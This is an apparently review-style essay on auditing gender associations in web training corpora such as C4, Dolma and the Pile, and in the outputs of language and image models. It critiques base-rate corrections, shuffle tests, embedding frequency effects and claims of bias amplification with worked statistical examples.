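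*Bootstrap Test*, a program for comparing two corpora text by text, cannot give a p-value below 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of bootstrap draws. With 999 draws the minimum is 0.001, so no place could pass the strict limit of 0.0008. The program's instructions suggest 9,999 draws.

Su and colleagues tested their models' answers for significance, first for each place separately and then for all places together. Even the least skewed model had significant results for 32 places, when chance would produce about three.

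In a corpus as large as C4, the greater danger is that nearly every difference will be statistically significant, however small. Suppose a corpus has two men's words for every women's word, and a place has 100,000 co-occurrences, a third of them with women's words. The simple formula would make a normalised share of 50.4 percent significant, although that is too close to even to justify calling the place female. It is better to choose a minimum difference before counting, such as five percentage points from an even normalised share, and to label a place only if its whole interval lies beyond that minimum.

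### Shuffling the words

A statistical test cannot show whether the measure itself is biased, but a researcher can check this by shuffling all the words in the corpus. Shuffling keeps "kitchen", "she" and "he" exactly as frequent as before and makes their neighbours random, so any gender association that remains comes from the measure.

The raw share fails this test because, in the shuffled version of the invented corpus, it would be about 33 percent for every place, which is the base rate. The normalised share with corpus-wide totals would be about 50 percent for every place, as it should be.

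But a useless measure can also pass the shuffling test. If the denominator counts only gender words in the kitchen sentences, for example, the share is close to 50 percent in almost any text, shuffled or not. The researcher should therefore also plant an association, for instance by adding women's words to kitchen sentences until their rate there is twice that of men's words. A good measure should then give about 67 percent.

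In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) ran the shuffle test on about 1.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia from 2021. They made five shuffled copies and averaged the results. In this corpus "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, and the eight men's words on their list together appear about three times as often as the eight women's words.

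The PMI difference did fairly well. It leaned slightly towards men at all word frequencies, with no clear difference between common and rare words. Part of the lean may come from taking logarithms of small counts. If chance produces two matches instead of the expected four, the logarithm falls by 0.69, but if it produces six, the logarithm rises by only 0.41. This makes the average too low, and more so for women's words because their counts are smaller.

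### Why word embeddings failed the test

Valentini and colleagues also tested measures based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. These measures subtract a word's average similarity to the men's words from its average similarity to the women's words. A positive result means the word leans towards women.

They trained embeddings with two common methods. GloVe fits the embeddings to a table of co-occurrence counts, and skip-gram learns them by predicting a word's neighbours. Both methods produced strong gender biases from the shuffled text. Common words leaned towards men, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words leaned towards women on average. None of these associations can be real, because the shuffled text has no meaningful contexts.

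The proposed explanation is that embeddings store a word's frequency along with its meaning, so common words end up with similar embeddings even when their meanings are unrelated. Since "he" is more common than "she", a common word such as "new" may look closer to "he" for that reason alone.

A follow-up study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It added a third method, FastText, and trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings. In all 78, the similarity between two words depended on how common they were.

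They then deleted random sentences containing "he" from ordinary, unshuffled Wikipedia until "he" appeared 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Random deletion should not change which words tend to appear near "he", so a good measure should give roughly the same results each time. But with GloVe, making "he" rare enough reversed the order of some words. "War" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler".

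The most extreme version has more than 300 uses of "she" for each "he", which no ordinary web corpus would have. The experiment therefore shows that frequency can distort the results, but not how much it does so in C4. The shuffled Wikipedia is better evidence of the size of the distortion because it keeps a realistic imbalance of about three to one.

This matters for how one reads a well-known result on common words. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, examined published embeddings that other researchers had trained on Common Crawl, the same archive that C4 comes from. They calculated what percentage of the most common words leaned towards men:

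| Most common words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

Caliskan and colleagues take this as direct evidence that English on the internet treats men as the default, but the shuffled Wikipedia produced the same kind of pattern without any associations in the text. Their measure cannot remove this problem by dividing the difference in similarity by a standard deviation, because the division changes the size of a word's score but not whether the word leans towards men or women.

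Some of the male lean may still be real. The common words with a clear male association include many about sport, engineering and war, and frequency alone seems unlikely to select those subjects. But in the unshuffled Wikipedia, the PMI difference showed no strong average bias at any frequency, so 93 percent is probably too high an estimate for the text itself. The researchers could not shuffle the original training text because they did not have it. Somebody could now train GloVe on C4 and on a shuffled copy, and compare the results.

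Co-occurrence counts are safer than embeddings for checking whether words for women appear near words like "kitchen". Embeddings are useful for detecting indirect associations, which a count of neighbouring words misses.

### A checklist for an audit

Besides the raw counts and corpus totals, an audit of gender and places should report:

- an interval for each place from resampling pages or websites, with the number of pages and websites that supplied the matches;
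- the ratio before and after removing repeated sentences;
- any smoothing or prior, and how the rare places change with a different setting;
- the number of places tested, the correction for it, and the smallest difference that counts as an imbalance;
- the results on shuffled text and on text with a planted association;
- the results with at least one other reasonable word list and distance.

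## What audits of C4 and other corpora have found

Su and colleagues found that in C4, words for women are most strongly associated with places such as beauty salons, nursing homes and kitchens, and words for men with places such as garages, wine cellars and office buildings. Audits of other corpora have covered occupations, diseases, adjectives and pronouns, and usually found more words for men than for women. Most of these audits report raw shares, so their results may partly reflect how often each corpus mentions each gender.

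### Places in C4

Su and colleagues calculated the NSGC, their frequency-corrected share, for each of the 62 places. They published one chart for each gender, showing the ten places with the highest shares:

| Women's words | Men's words |
|---|---|
| Beauty salon | Wine cellar |
| Bus stop | Game room |
| Food market | Industrial park |
| Art gallery | Home gym |
| Nursing home | Garage |
| Kitchen | Supermarket |
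| Rehabilitation center | Home theater |
| Bedroom | Office building |
| Clinic | Restaurant |
| Gym | Private car |

The charts show the shares as bars without printing the numbers. The women's and men's shares for each place add up to 1, so the two charts show opposite ends of a single ranking. Su and colleagues give no values for the 42 places in between, which include the laundry room, the children's room, the hospital and the sports field.

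They summarise the result as women's words co-occurring disproportionately with private places, and men's words dominating public or "symbolically masculine" ones. The two lists do not bear out the part about women. Nineteen of the 62 places are private, so ten places drawn at random would include about three. The women's list has two, the kitchen and the bedroom. The men's list has five: the wine cellar, game room, home gym, garage and home theater. (The private car counts as public, under transport.)

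These numbers are also too small to show the opposite tendency. About a third of random lists would have two or fewer private places, and about one in seven would have five or more. The full ranking may still support the summary, for instance if most of the other twelve private places lean slightly towards women. Nobody can check that from the published charts.

The lists fit a narrower description better. Four of the women's ten places offer care or beauty treatment, while four of the men's are rooms for leisure at home and two are workplaces. Other entries are hard to explain. The women's list includes the food market and the gym, while the men's includes the supermarket and the home gym. A stereotype about shopping would put both food shops on the same list, and one about exercise would do the same with both gyms.

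Chance may explain some of these odd results. Thirteen of the twenty places have two-word names, which tend to be rarer than single words, and a rarely mentioned place can get an extreme share from a handful of sentences. Wine cellars and home theaters probably appear mostly on pages that sell houses or equipment, where few sentences mention a person. Su and colleagues do not report a margin of error or how many sentences each share is based on.

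The unclear denominator also affects how to read the lists. The beauty salon's presence on the women's list fits corpus-wide totals somewhat better than totals from the retrieved pages, because dividing by the latter would have removed much of the salon's link with women. But one location is weak evidence, and the supermarket and the bus stop don't obviously fit either kind of total.

### How much more often men are mentioned

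Raw shares from other corpora are hard to interpret without a base rate. The model developers who have published figures mostly counted documents rather than words. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language model of that name, reports how many documents in the English part of the training data contain pronouns of each gender. Of the documents with any pronoun for a person ("they" included), 50.7 percent contain "he", "him", "his" or "himself", and 28.5 percent contain "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". Documents with a pronoun for a person are 75 percent of the total, so masculine pronouns appear in about 38 percent of all the documents and feminine pronouns in about 21 percent.

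*ROBBIE* (2023), a paper on testing language models for bias, counted the documents containing men's and women's pronouns in several public datasets. Men's pronouns appeared in more documents than women's in most of them, and the ratio was highest for Hacker News, a site where people share and discuss technology news. It also cites figures for the training data of Google's PaLM model, in which 30 percent of documents contained men's pronouns and 14 percent contained women's.

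Word counts give larger ratios. In the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news text that researchers used before web corpora became common, men's pronouns were about three times as frequent as women's. In the English Wikipedia text from the shuffling experiment, "he" was 3.4 times as frequent as "she". One reason for Wikipedia's imbalance is its biographies, fewer than 18 percent of which are about women, according to a finding that Thaler and colleagues cite.

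| Text | What the researchers counted | Men's count / women's count |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 training data | Documents with a pronoun | 1.8 |
| PaLM training data | Documents with a pronoun | 2.1 |
| Hacker News | Documents with a pronoun | 3.8 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | Pronouns | about 3 |
| English Wikipedia, 2021 | "he" and "she" only | 3.4 |

Counting the documents that contain a pronoun, rather than its occurrences, can hide much of an imbalance, so the Llama 2 data may be no more balanced than Wikipedia. Suppose 50 of 100 pages contain "he" ten times each and 28 contain "she" five times each. "He" then appears on 1.8 times as many pages as "she" but occurs 3.6 times as often. Long documents also tend to contain both pronouns, which brings the ratio of documents closer to 1.

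The imbalance is reversed for the words "female" and "male" in the Llama 2 data. About 6 percent of the documents contain a term that describes gender or sex, and of these, 50.0 percent contain "female" and 39.1 percent contain "male". Meta's researchers suggest that this may reflect markedness, the habit of specifying gender only when it is less expected. For example, people write "a female pilot" more readily than "a male pilot" because they assume that a pilot is a man.

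Writers sometimes mention a person's gender because it is unusual in that setting, which complicates any count that includes "female" and "male" in its word lists, as the count of C4 does. For example, "She was the first female mechanic at the garage" adds to the women's count for garages, even though it implies that women are unusual there. Pronouns are much more common than "female" and "male", so the effect is probably small for most places, but it could matter more for places where the text seldom mentions women.

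### Occupations in Dolma

Thaler and colleagues found that only 28 of 220 occupations appear more often with women's words than with men's in Dolma. Homemaker has the highest share of women's words, at 84.8 percent. Neither result is corrected for base rates.

On their scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (words for one gender only), the average score is 0.25. For an occupation that leans towards men, that means three men's words for every women's word. They also give scores for 22 sectors. These are the eight furthest from an even split and the eight closest to it:

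| Furthest from even | Score | Closest to even | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | Healthcare support | 0.01 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | Cleaning | 0.02 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | Personal care and service | 0.08 |
| Management | 0.30 | Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 |
| Transportation | 0.30 | Administrative support | 0.10 |
| Protective service | 0.29 | Sales | 0.11 |
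| Installation and repair | 0.27 | Education and libraries | 0.14 |
| Business and finance | 0.26 | Community and social service | 0.15 |

The lowest scores look too low to be averages across occupations. An average of 0.01 would mean that nearly every healthcare support job is within a percentage point or two of an even split. Thaler and colleagues may have added up the words for each whole sector before calculating its score. Jobs that lean towards women would then cancel out jobs that lean towards men.

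The count of 28 depends heavily on the lack of a correction for word frequency. An occupation needs a raw share above 50 percent to count as female without the correction, but only a share above the corpus's base rate with it. That base rate is 33 percent if men's words are twice as common as women's words. An occupation with a raw share of 40 percent, which Thaler and colleagues count as male, would have a normalised share of 57 percent at that base rate.

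They do not report Dolma's base rate, but their figures give a rough idea of how much it matters. If the 28 female occupations were all almost evenly split, an average distance of 0.25 would put the mean women's share across the 220 occupations at 25 percent. If all 28 were as female as homemaker, the mean would be 34 percent. The true mean must lie between these two figures, and the pronoun counts above make a base rate of 30 percent, near the middle of that range, plausible. At that base rate, occupations as a group might lean towards neither gender, and the number classed as female could be several times 28.

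The sector scores support the same conclusion. Any sector with a score below 0.167 has an average women's share above 33 percent, whichever way its occupations lean. All eight sectors on the right of the table score below this, so correcting for two men's words per women's word would make them all lean towards women. For nursing assistants and cleaners, this is more believable than near-perfect balance. Construction and computing would still lean towards men, with corrected women's shares of roughly 23 and 31 percent if each sector's score reflects its pooled words.

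The figure of 28 out of 220 therefore reflects both the general surplus of men's words and the stereotypes attached to particular jobs. Thaler and colleagues could separate the two with a single count of the gender words in Dolma.

They also compared the text with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, choosing American figures because less than 2 percent of Dolma is in languages other than English and much of it comes from Western countries. In most occupations, women's share of the gender words was lower than women's share of the workers. The differences between occupations still resembled those in the labour market, with women's words more common near personal care jobs and men's words more common near construction jobs.

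A low base rate alone would produce this combination. If half the workers in an occupation are women, and the text mentions them half as often as their male colleagues, women's share of the gender words is 33 percent, which is 17 percentage points below their share of the jobs. The same halving would also lower women's share in every other occupation, but ranking the occupations by that share would give the same order.

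Comparing text with employment figures is also difficult because a gender word in a sentence may not refer to the worker. "Her plumber arrived late" adds to the count for women, although the woman is the customer. References to customers, patients and relatives all add gender words, and for an occupation such as plumber they may well make the count less male than the workforce. The shortfall of women in the text could therefore be larger than it appears from the raw shares.

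### Diseases and the effect of a wide window

In RedPajama, the balance is closer to even around mentions of 18 diseases. Hansen and colleagues found that 43.6 percent of the gendered words within 50 words of a disease mention referred to women and 56.4 percent to men. They compare these figures with the US population, which is 50.9 percent female, and conclude that the text under-represents women.

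Correcting for the base rate could reverse the conclusion. The men's count near diseases is only 1.3 times the women's count, while the pronoun ratios in the table above range from 1.8 to 3.8. None of those ratios is for RedPajama, so the comparison is loose, but text about these diseases may well mention women more, relative to men, than other text does. A different set of 18 diseases could also have given a different total, since this one includes prostate cancer, which only affects people with a prostate, and lupus, which mainly affects women.

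The comparison with patients is more useful for single diseases. Words for women were overrepresented near HIV/AIDS and underrepresented near rheumatoid arthritis, relative to women's share of patients. In the United States, most people with HIV are men and most people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, so in both cases the gender split is more even in the text than among patients.

The wide window could cause both differences, because it also takes in doctors, relatives and people in the next paragraph. Another plausible reason for the HIV difference is that many articles discuss pregnancy and mother-to-child transmission. Hansen and colleagues also counted words in a 20-word window, and comparing the same diseases there would help to separate these explanations. If the wide window is responsible, the narrower one should show more men's words near HIV and more women's words near arthritis.

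Hansen and colleagues warn against treating real-world prevalence as the ideal for a training corpus. Even an accurate association could do harm if a model learned it too strongly and, for example, treated lupus as a disease that only women have.

### Words that describe women and men

The audits so far start with a list of places, jobs or diseases. *The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the training corpus of that name, instead looks for the adjectives and adverbs most strongly linked with "he" or "she". For every word, the researchers calculated how much more often it shares a sentence with one pronoun than with the other, and multiplied the difference by the square root of the word's frequency:

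score = (rate with "he" − rate with "she") × √frequency.

Like a test statistic, this score favours common words, so the ranking does not show which words have the most lopsided shares.

"Military", "criminal" and "offensive" were among the words that leaned most towards men, and "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" were among those that leaned towards women. These fit familiar stereotypes, but "offensive" may come partly from sports reports, where it describes players on the attacking side. Many of the sentences with "criminal" probably come from a large set of American court documents, one of the Pile's 22 sources. The same words could rank differently in C4, which contains only web pages and excludes many on sexual subjects because of its blocked-word list.

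The paper's description does not specify what "rate" means. The score corrects for the greater frequency of "he" if the rate is the number of shared sentences per use of the pronoun. If it is instead the proportion of the adjective's sentences that contain the pronoun, there is no correction, and every word's score shifts towards men. The strongest associations with women would hold under either definition, because without the correction they would have appeared despite that shift.

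Belem and colleagues measured words of all kinds in the Pile, correcting for how often each pronoun occurs. For each word that occurs near both "she" and "he", they subtracted its PMI with "he" from its PMI with "she". The median difference was −0.13, which corresponds to a normalised share of 47 percent for women if they used natural logarithms. The typical word therefore leans only slightly towards men after the correction. Small counts may explain part of this lean, as in the shuffled Wikipedia.

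*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes two newer and much larger corpora from Common Crawl. One of them, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as C4, drawn from 96 snapshots of the web. Its developers found that "man" is relatively over-represented, but that associations with gender, religion and age are not strong overall. The most skewed associations they found involved religion and dating, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles".

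The second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, is the part of FineWeb that a classifier labeled educational, about 1.3 trillion tokens. Its developers found "man" associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", which they consider typical of educational text about history and health. A filter that does not select for gender can therefore change which words appear near "man" and "woman" by changing the mix of topics.

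The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept relatively more pages about education, history and politics, and relatively fewer about business, entertainment, and travel and real estate. Property listings are probably a major source of sentences about kitchens, garages and wine cellars. A count of places in FineWeb-Edu would draw more on pages about history and less on property listings than a count in FineWeb, so the two could give different gender shares for the same room.

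### The tone of sentences about women and men

Elazar and colleagues asked whether corpora describe women and men in equally positive language. They used a program to score how positive or negative the wording is in sentences that contain men's or women's pronouns, or terms for religious and racial groups. They then averaged the scores in nine corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama. They left out a tenth, The Stack, because it consists of programming code, and they used a 10 percent sample of some of the others.

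For most terms, including the pronouns, sentences were neutral or weakly positive on average. The main exceptions were terms containing "black", whose sentences were more negative in every corpus. Each term's scores varied little between corpora, so C4's blocked-word list does not seem to have made its sentences about women or men much more positive than those in corpora without such a list.

*The Pile* also reports a sentiment analysis and finds no significant difference between men and women. But its scores for most demographic terms were weakly negative, whereas Elazar and colleagues found weakly positive scores in the same corpus. They attribute the discrepancy to method, since they scored whole sentences and the Pile's developers scored only the words that most often appear with each term. A score slightly above or below zero is therefore weak evidence about the text. It is safer to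 compare scores for women and men produced by the same method, and neither team found much difference between those.

Average sentiment can be equal for women and men in a corpus that stereotypes both. "She was happy in her new kitchen" and "He was happy in his new garage" are equally positive, so a corpus full of such pairs would show no difference. *The Pile* lists words that show this in real text. Its corpus links "married" with women and "military" with men, without a clear difference in sentiment.

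### Which results can be compared

The main audits differ in almost every choice a researcher can make:

| Corpus | Target terms | Window | Correction for base rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 62 places | Sentence | Yes, with an unclear denominator | Beauty salon and kitchen among the ten most female places; garage and wine cellar among the ten most male |
| Dolma | 220 occupations | Sentence | None | 28 occupations have more women's words than men's |
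| RedPajama | 18 diseases | 100 words | None | Women's words are 44% of gender words |
| The Pile | Adjectives and adverbs | Sentence | Unclear | "Military" leans towards men, "married" towards women |
| Llama 2 training data | None; pronouns only | Document | Not applicable | Men's pronouns in 1.8 times as many documents as women's |
| Nine corpora, including C4 | None; tone of the wording | Sentence | Not applicable | Neutral or weakly positive for both genders |

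The document counts for Llama 2, PaLM and the datasets in *ROBBIE* measure the same thing and are comparable, with some allowance for differences in document length. The pronoun counts for Wikipedia and the One Billion Word Benchmark are also comparable with each other. Between the two groups, only the direction of the imbalance is comparable, and both favour men.

The Dolma and RedPajama results are both raw shares. Words for women make up 25 to 34 percent of the gender words near the average occupation in Dolma, and 44 percent of those near diseases in RedPajama. The gap is large enough that text about illness probably mentions women more, relative to men, than text about work does. But the size of the gap means little, because the two studies used different corpora, word lists and windows, and the wider window in the disease study would weaken any strong imbalance.

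The C4 shares are normalised, so they cannot be compared with either of them. None of these audits counts activities such as cooking or driving, so they do not show whether C4 links women with cooking as well as with kitchens.

Su and colleagues could make their results comparable, without recounting anything, by publishing the two numbers their formula uses for each gender and place, the co-occurrence count and the total they divided it by. Publishing these 248 numbers would make clear what the total means, provide the data for the 42 missing places, and let readers calculate raw shares for C4 on the same basis as the shares for Dolma.

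## Comparing the corpus with what models say

Thaler and colleagues found that text generated by the language model OLMo 7B mentions men around occupations even more than its training corpus does. The model was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, the public corpus in which they had counted gender words near 220 occupations. Most other studies have to compare a model with text that may not have been in its training data.

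### OLMo and its own corpus

Thaler and colleagues gave the base model 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation. Thirteen were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", five praised the worker and five criticised them. They generated 50 continuations of each sentence under four settings that control word choice. This produced about a million texts from the base model, and over three million in total with two versions that had further training.

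They classed a text as male if it contained men's words and no women's words, and as female in the opposite case. They discarded texts with words for both genders or neither.

On their scale of distance from an even split, the average occupation scored 0.25 in Dolma and 0.35 in the base model's output. For an occupation that leans towards men, this is a change from 75 to 85 percent male. Women's share fell by 8.5 percentage points on average. These are some of the scores by sector:

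| Sector | Dolma | OLMo base model |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Transportation | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The choice of prompt and of word-picking setting made little difference. Together they explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share.

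The bottom of the table shows that the base model follows the raw shares in its corpus, not the normalised ones. Cleaning and healthcare support are almost evenly split in the raw counts, but would probably lean clearly towards women after a correction for base rates. The model's output for both is also close to even, as expected from training to predict the next word.

### Where the idea of bias amplification comes from

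Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model shows bias amplification, meaning that its output is more skewed than the data it learned from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure in *Men Also Like Shopping*, a study of programs that label images. They trained one program on labelled photographs to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it, and analysed 212 activities, such as cooking, driving and coaching.

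Amplification is calculated separately for each activity, using the gender that has more than half of that activity's training images. It is that gender's raw share of the images according to the program's labels for new photographs, minus its raw share according to the training labels.

Men were doing the cooking in 33 percent of the training images of cooking, but in only 16 percent of the program's predictions. For serving, men's share fell from 40 to 12 percent. For tuning an instrument or an engine, it rose from 88 to 100 percent. The average amplification of gender imbalance was 5 percentage points, but only 46 percent of the activities showed any.

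A program that must give a single answer can amplify a bias even if it has learned the correct proportion. Suppose a photograph shows somebody cooking, but the person is too blurred to identify. If 67 percent of cooks in the training images are women, the program will make the fewest mistakes by answering "woman" every time. Over many unclear photographs, the share of cooks it labels as women rises well above 67 percent.

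Zhao and colleagues compared the same kind of label on the same kind of photograph before and after training, which gave them a major advantage over later studies of language models. Thaler and colleagues, for example, compared word counts in sentences with a classification of whole texts.

### How much the counting rule adds

Discarding every text that mentions both genders makes the remaining ones look more lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of the gender words in a set of texts are men's words, and each text has three gender words chosen independently. The chance that all three are men's words is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, and the chance that all three are women's is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. Among the texts that survive the rule, the male share is

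0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 77%.

The underlying text has not changed at all. The effect is larger for a stronger lean:

| Independent gender words per text | Starting from 60% men's words | Starting from 75% men's words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 96% |

Two independent gender words per text would therefore be more than enough to turn the 75 percent in Dolma into the 85 percent in the output. But gender words are far from independent. Once a text about a plumber contains "he", the next gender word is probably "his". If every text used words of only one gender, the rule would change nothing. The real effect must lie between these extremes.

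The sector scores give a rough idea of where. Log odds, here the logarithm of men's share divided by women's share, are convenient because the counting rule simply multiplies them by the number of independent words. A straight line fitted to the published scores for all 22 sectors is approximately

log odds in the output = 0.14 + 1.3 × log odds in Dolma.

The sectors lie close to this line, with a correlation of about 0.96. The scores show only the distance from an even split, so the direction has to come from the reported changes in women's share. The scores are also rounded, so the fit is only approximate.

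The 1.3 means that the output exaggerates any gender lean a sector already has. The counting rule would produce exactly this exaggeration if each text had the equivalent of 1.3 independent gender words, which is easy to believe. The rule alone may therefore explain why OLMo's output exaggerates stereotypes.

The 0.14 is a small extra shift towards men, which would make an evenly split sector about 53 percent male. The counting rule cannot explain this shift, because it leaves an even split unchanged. It also cannot explain why personal care leans towards women by 8 points in Dolma but by only 2 in the output. However, Dolma's sentences also contain gendered words that refer to clients and patients, such as "her" in "her hairdresser", and an opening like "The hairdresser went to" makes such words less likely. A small shift towards men is therefore plausible but not certain.

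Thaler and colleagues could settle this with the texts they already have. They could count the individual gender words in the model's output, as they did for Dolma, or apply the single-gender rule to Dolma passages of the same length.

Another weakness is that their formula for amplification keeps the sign when it subtracts women's share in the data from women's share in the output. An occupation that falls from 80 percent female in the data to 70 percent in the output gets the same score as one that falls from 20 to 10 percent, although the first has moved closer to an even split and the second further away. The average of −8.5 points therefore measures a shift towards men, which doesn't necessarily strengthen stereotypes.

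### Captions and prompts in image models

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that a mismatch between training text and prompts caused most of the apparent bias amplification in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The researchers searched LAION with WIMBD.

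For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 random training images whose captions named the occupation. They then generated 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A classifier judged whether each face looked male or female, and they kept only the images for which it was at least 90 percent confident. They measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

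amplification = |women's percentage in generated images − 50| − |women's percentage in training images − 50|.

The average difference between the training images and the generated ones was 12.6 percentage points. Engineers, for example, were 25 percent female in the training images and 10 percent female in the generated ones.

The prompts never mentioned gender, while about 60 percent of the captions did. Caption writers specified gender more often when it was unexpected. Captions included a gender word for 68 percent of the training images of female mechanics and 30 percent of those of male mechanics. Among training images of engineers, 40 percent of those whose captions mentioned gender showed women, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The prompts resembled the captions without gender words, and the model almost exactly reproduced the gender proportions in the training images with such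 captions.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. In one version they excluded captions with gender words. In another they used a text-similarity program to choose the 500 captions closest to the prompt in wording.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
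| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.4 |

The closest match removes about two thirds of the amplification. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, hardly any remained.

The wording also changed which people "president" referred to. Images with "president" in their captions showed heads of companies, clubs and basketball teams, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produced images of national leaders. Counts of places have the same problem with words such as "study", which can mean a room or an activity.

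To predict a model's answers to neutral prompts, a researcher should therefore look for text in which the gender word follows a neutral mention, as in "The mechanic wiped his hands", and exclude phrases such as "a female mechanic".

### Six models and 62 places

Su and colleagues had no matched pair of model and training corpus, because C4 is not the documented training set of all six models they tested. Phi-3, for instance, was trained partly on synthetic text, and the DeepSeek model on two trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They acknowledge that their results show general trends, not the cause of bias in a particular model.

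They asked each model 30 times who was more likely to be found in a place, men or women. They also looked at the probabilities the models gave to each answer, and tested whether private or public places as a group leaned towards one gender:

| Model | Places with a significant lean, out of 62 | Private places as a group | Public places as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 62 | Women | Women |
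| Llama 3 8B | 59 | No significant lean | Men |
| Qwen2 7B | 58 | No significant lean | Women |
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | No significant lean (borderline for men) | Men |
| GPT-4 | 55 | No significant lean | No significant lean |
| DeepSeek 7B | 32 | No significant lean | No significant lean |

After correction for testing many places, a place counted as significant only if at least 23 of 30 answers were for the same gender, so the models' preferences for particular places were strong. GPT-4 refused to choose in about a quarter of cases.

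The order of the options affects these answers. When the question offered "women or men" instead of "men or women", Llama 3 favoured the same gender as under the other wordings in only 42 percent of comparisons. To address this, Su and colleagues pooled the answers to five wordings, and Llama 3 still had a significant lean for 58 places. But four of the five wordings put men first, so a model that always chose the first option would answer "men" 40 times out of 50 and show a significant lean for every place. A fair test would use each order equally often.

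None of the models shows the full stereotype of women in private places and men in public ones. Su and colleagues write that Phi-3 clearly divides the two, but their own test shows it leaning towards women in both, more strongly in private places. The tests also need checking, because they report 60 degrees of freedom for each one. That figure depends on how many values are compared, and it fits neither 19 private places nor 43 public ones.

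Five of the six models show no significant link between women and private places. Su and colleagues report such a link in C4, but their published C4 lists do not show it, so the models and the corpus may not differ on this point.

The corpus and the models agree better on individual places. Su and colleagues describe the models as associating kitchens, beauty salons and nursing homes with women, and garages, game rooms and industrial parks with men. All six fall on the same side in the C4 lists. However, the gym is among the most female places in C4 but leans towards men in the models.

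These are mostly places with strong stereotypes, so the agreement is not surprising. A better test would correlate the shares in C4 with the models' probabilities for all 62 places. Su and colleagues have both sets of numbers but report correlations only between pairs of models, all above 0.6.

### A forced choice is not a share

The models' answers are much more extreme than any share in text would be, partly because the question asks who is *more likely* to be in a place. If a model estimates that 60 percent of the people in kitchens are women, it should answer "women" every time. Thirty identical answers are therefore compatible with a mild imbalance in the text, and it would be a mistake to compare that 100 percent with a share in the text.

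The same objection applies to the comparison with the real world. Su and colleagues found figures for a few strongly stereotyped places:

| Place | Real-world figure | Average probability in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty salon | 52% of men and 72% of women had used professional salon services | 0.6% for men |
| Nursing home | 32 to 33% of residents are men | 2.2% for men |
| Factory and industrial park | 27 to 37% of industrial and manufacturing workers are women | 4.3% for women |

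They conclude that models amplify real-world imbalances. But "women" is the correct answer for nursing homes, and 97.8 percent is the probability given to that answer, not an estimate of the share of residents who are women. Asking the models for a percentage could show what they would estimate.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that the real-world figures are weak. The salon survey covers only Chicago and is more than a decade old. It asked whether people had *ever* used a salon, which is weak evidence of who is there on a given day. The nursing home figures cover only the United States, and the industrial figures describe a workforce rather than the people in a particular building.

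Lowering a model's temperature setting can make its answers even more skewed. At a temperature of 1, a program picks each answer with the probability the model assigns it. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Su and colleagues measured the skew on a scale from 0 (equally many answers for each gender) to 1 (always the same gender). DeepSeek scored 0.17 at a temperature of 1, 0.46 at 0.5 and 0.94 at 0, so its answers went from nearly balanced to almost completely one-sided with no change in the model or its training text.

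### Planning a city and describing its users

Su and colleagues also tested whether these associations affect how GPT-4, Qwen2 and DeepSeek perform practical tasks. In the first task, the model acted as an urban planner for a community that was either 80 percent men or 80 percent women. It had to choose between a stereotypically male facility (an industrial park, mosque or sports field) and a stereotypically female one (a beauty salon, shopping mall or nursing home).

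They summarised the choices as odds ratios, where 1 would mean that the residents' gender made no difference. The ratios were 0.64 and 0.21 for DeepSeek, and 0.00 and 0.12 for GPT-4. DeepSeek also cited links between gender and places as reasons for its choice in 52.5 percent of its answers, Qwen2 in 74 percent and GPT-4 in 94.5 percent. The last figure does not quite fit the stated 120 answers per model, since 113 answers would be 94.2 percent and 114 would be 95 percent.

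The prompt makes such reasoning likely because the residents' gender is the only fact it gives about the community. A real planner would also know the residents' ages and which facilities already exist. Adding those facts to the prompt would show whether the models still relied on gender when they had more relevant information.

Some of the explanations were wrong even if the choice itself was defensible. One answer mistook a community of 80 percent men for one of 80 percent Muslims and recommended a mosque. Another treated a mostly female community as elderly and recommended a nursing home. These errors are better evidence of harm than the odds ratios, because no reasonable view of planning would justify them.

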